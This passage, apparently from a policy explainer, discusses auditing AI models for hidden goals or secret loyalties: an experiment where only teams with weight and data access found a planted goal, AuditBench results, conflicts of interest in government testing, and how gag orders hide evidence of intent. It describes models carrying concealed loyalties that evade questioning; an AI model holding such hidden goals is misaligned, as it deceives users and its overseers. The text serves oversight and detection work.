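FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI*, a commentary from an American think tank, describes an experiment in which several teams looked for a hidden goal in a model. The teams with access to the weights and training data found it, and the team that could only question the model did not. In AuditBench, however, the investigator did best with tools that needed no access to the model's internals. Those tools still failed on many models, and none could have shown who wanted the behavior.

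FAI also points out a conflict of interest. The US government bodies best placed to test models for hidden loyalties belong to the executive branch. They have good reason to look for a loyalty to China or to a developer, but much less reason to look for one to the president. FAI wants Congress to give the job to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent body. It argues that developers would benefit too, because they could tell an official who wanted a secret loyalty that auditors would discover it, a claim that would often be untrue today.

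#### What a gag order leaves

A gag order blocks access to the best evidence of intent. The company can't hand over records that mention the order, and its engineers can't truthfully answer questions about it. An auditor working inside the company may have to accept the same secrecy before seeing anything. Outsiders can still study downloaded weights, but these provide the least evidence of intent.

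Refusing to answer can be revealing, as with a warrant canary. If a company answers every question about its training except those on one subject, an auditor can report the gap without knowing the reason for it. That report wouldn't prove that a government was involved, because companies also withhold answers to protect trade secrets.

A court or an auditor with security clearance could read the order in private and compare it with the training records to check whether the change went further than the order allowed. The public might learn only that an independent check had taken place. The law would have to let the company show them the order, and the company would have to keep its records for as long as the gag lasts. Otherwise, by the time the gag ended, the company could have deleted the training data and the engineers could have forgotten why they made the change.
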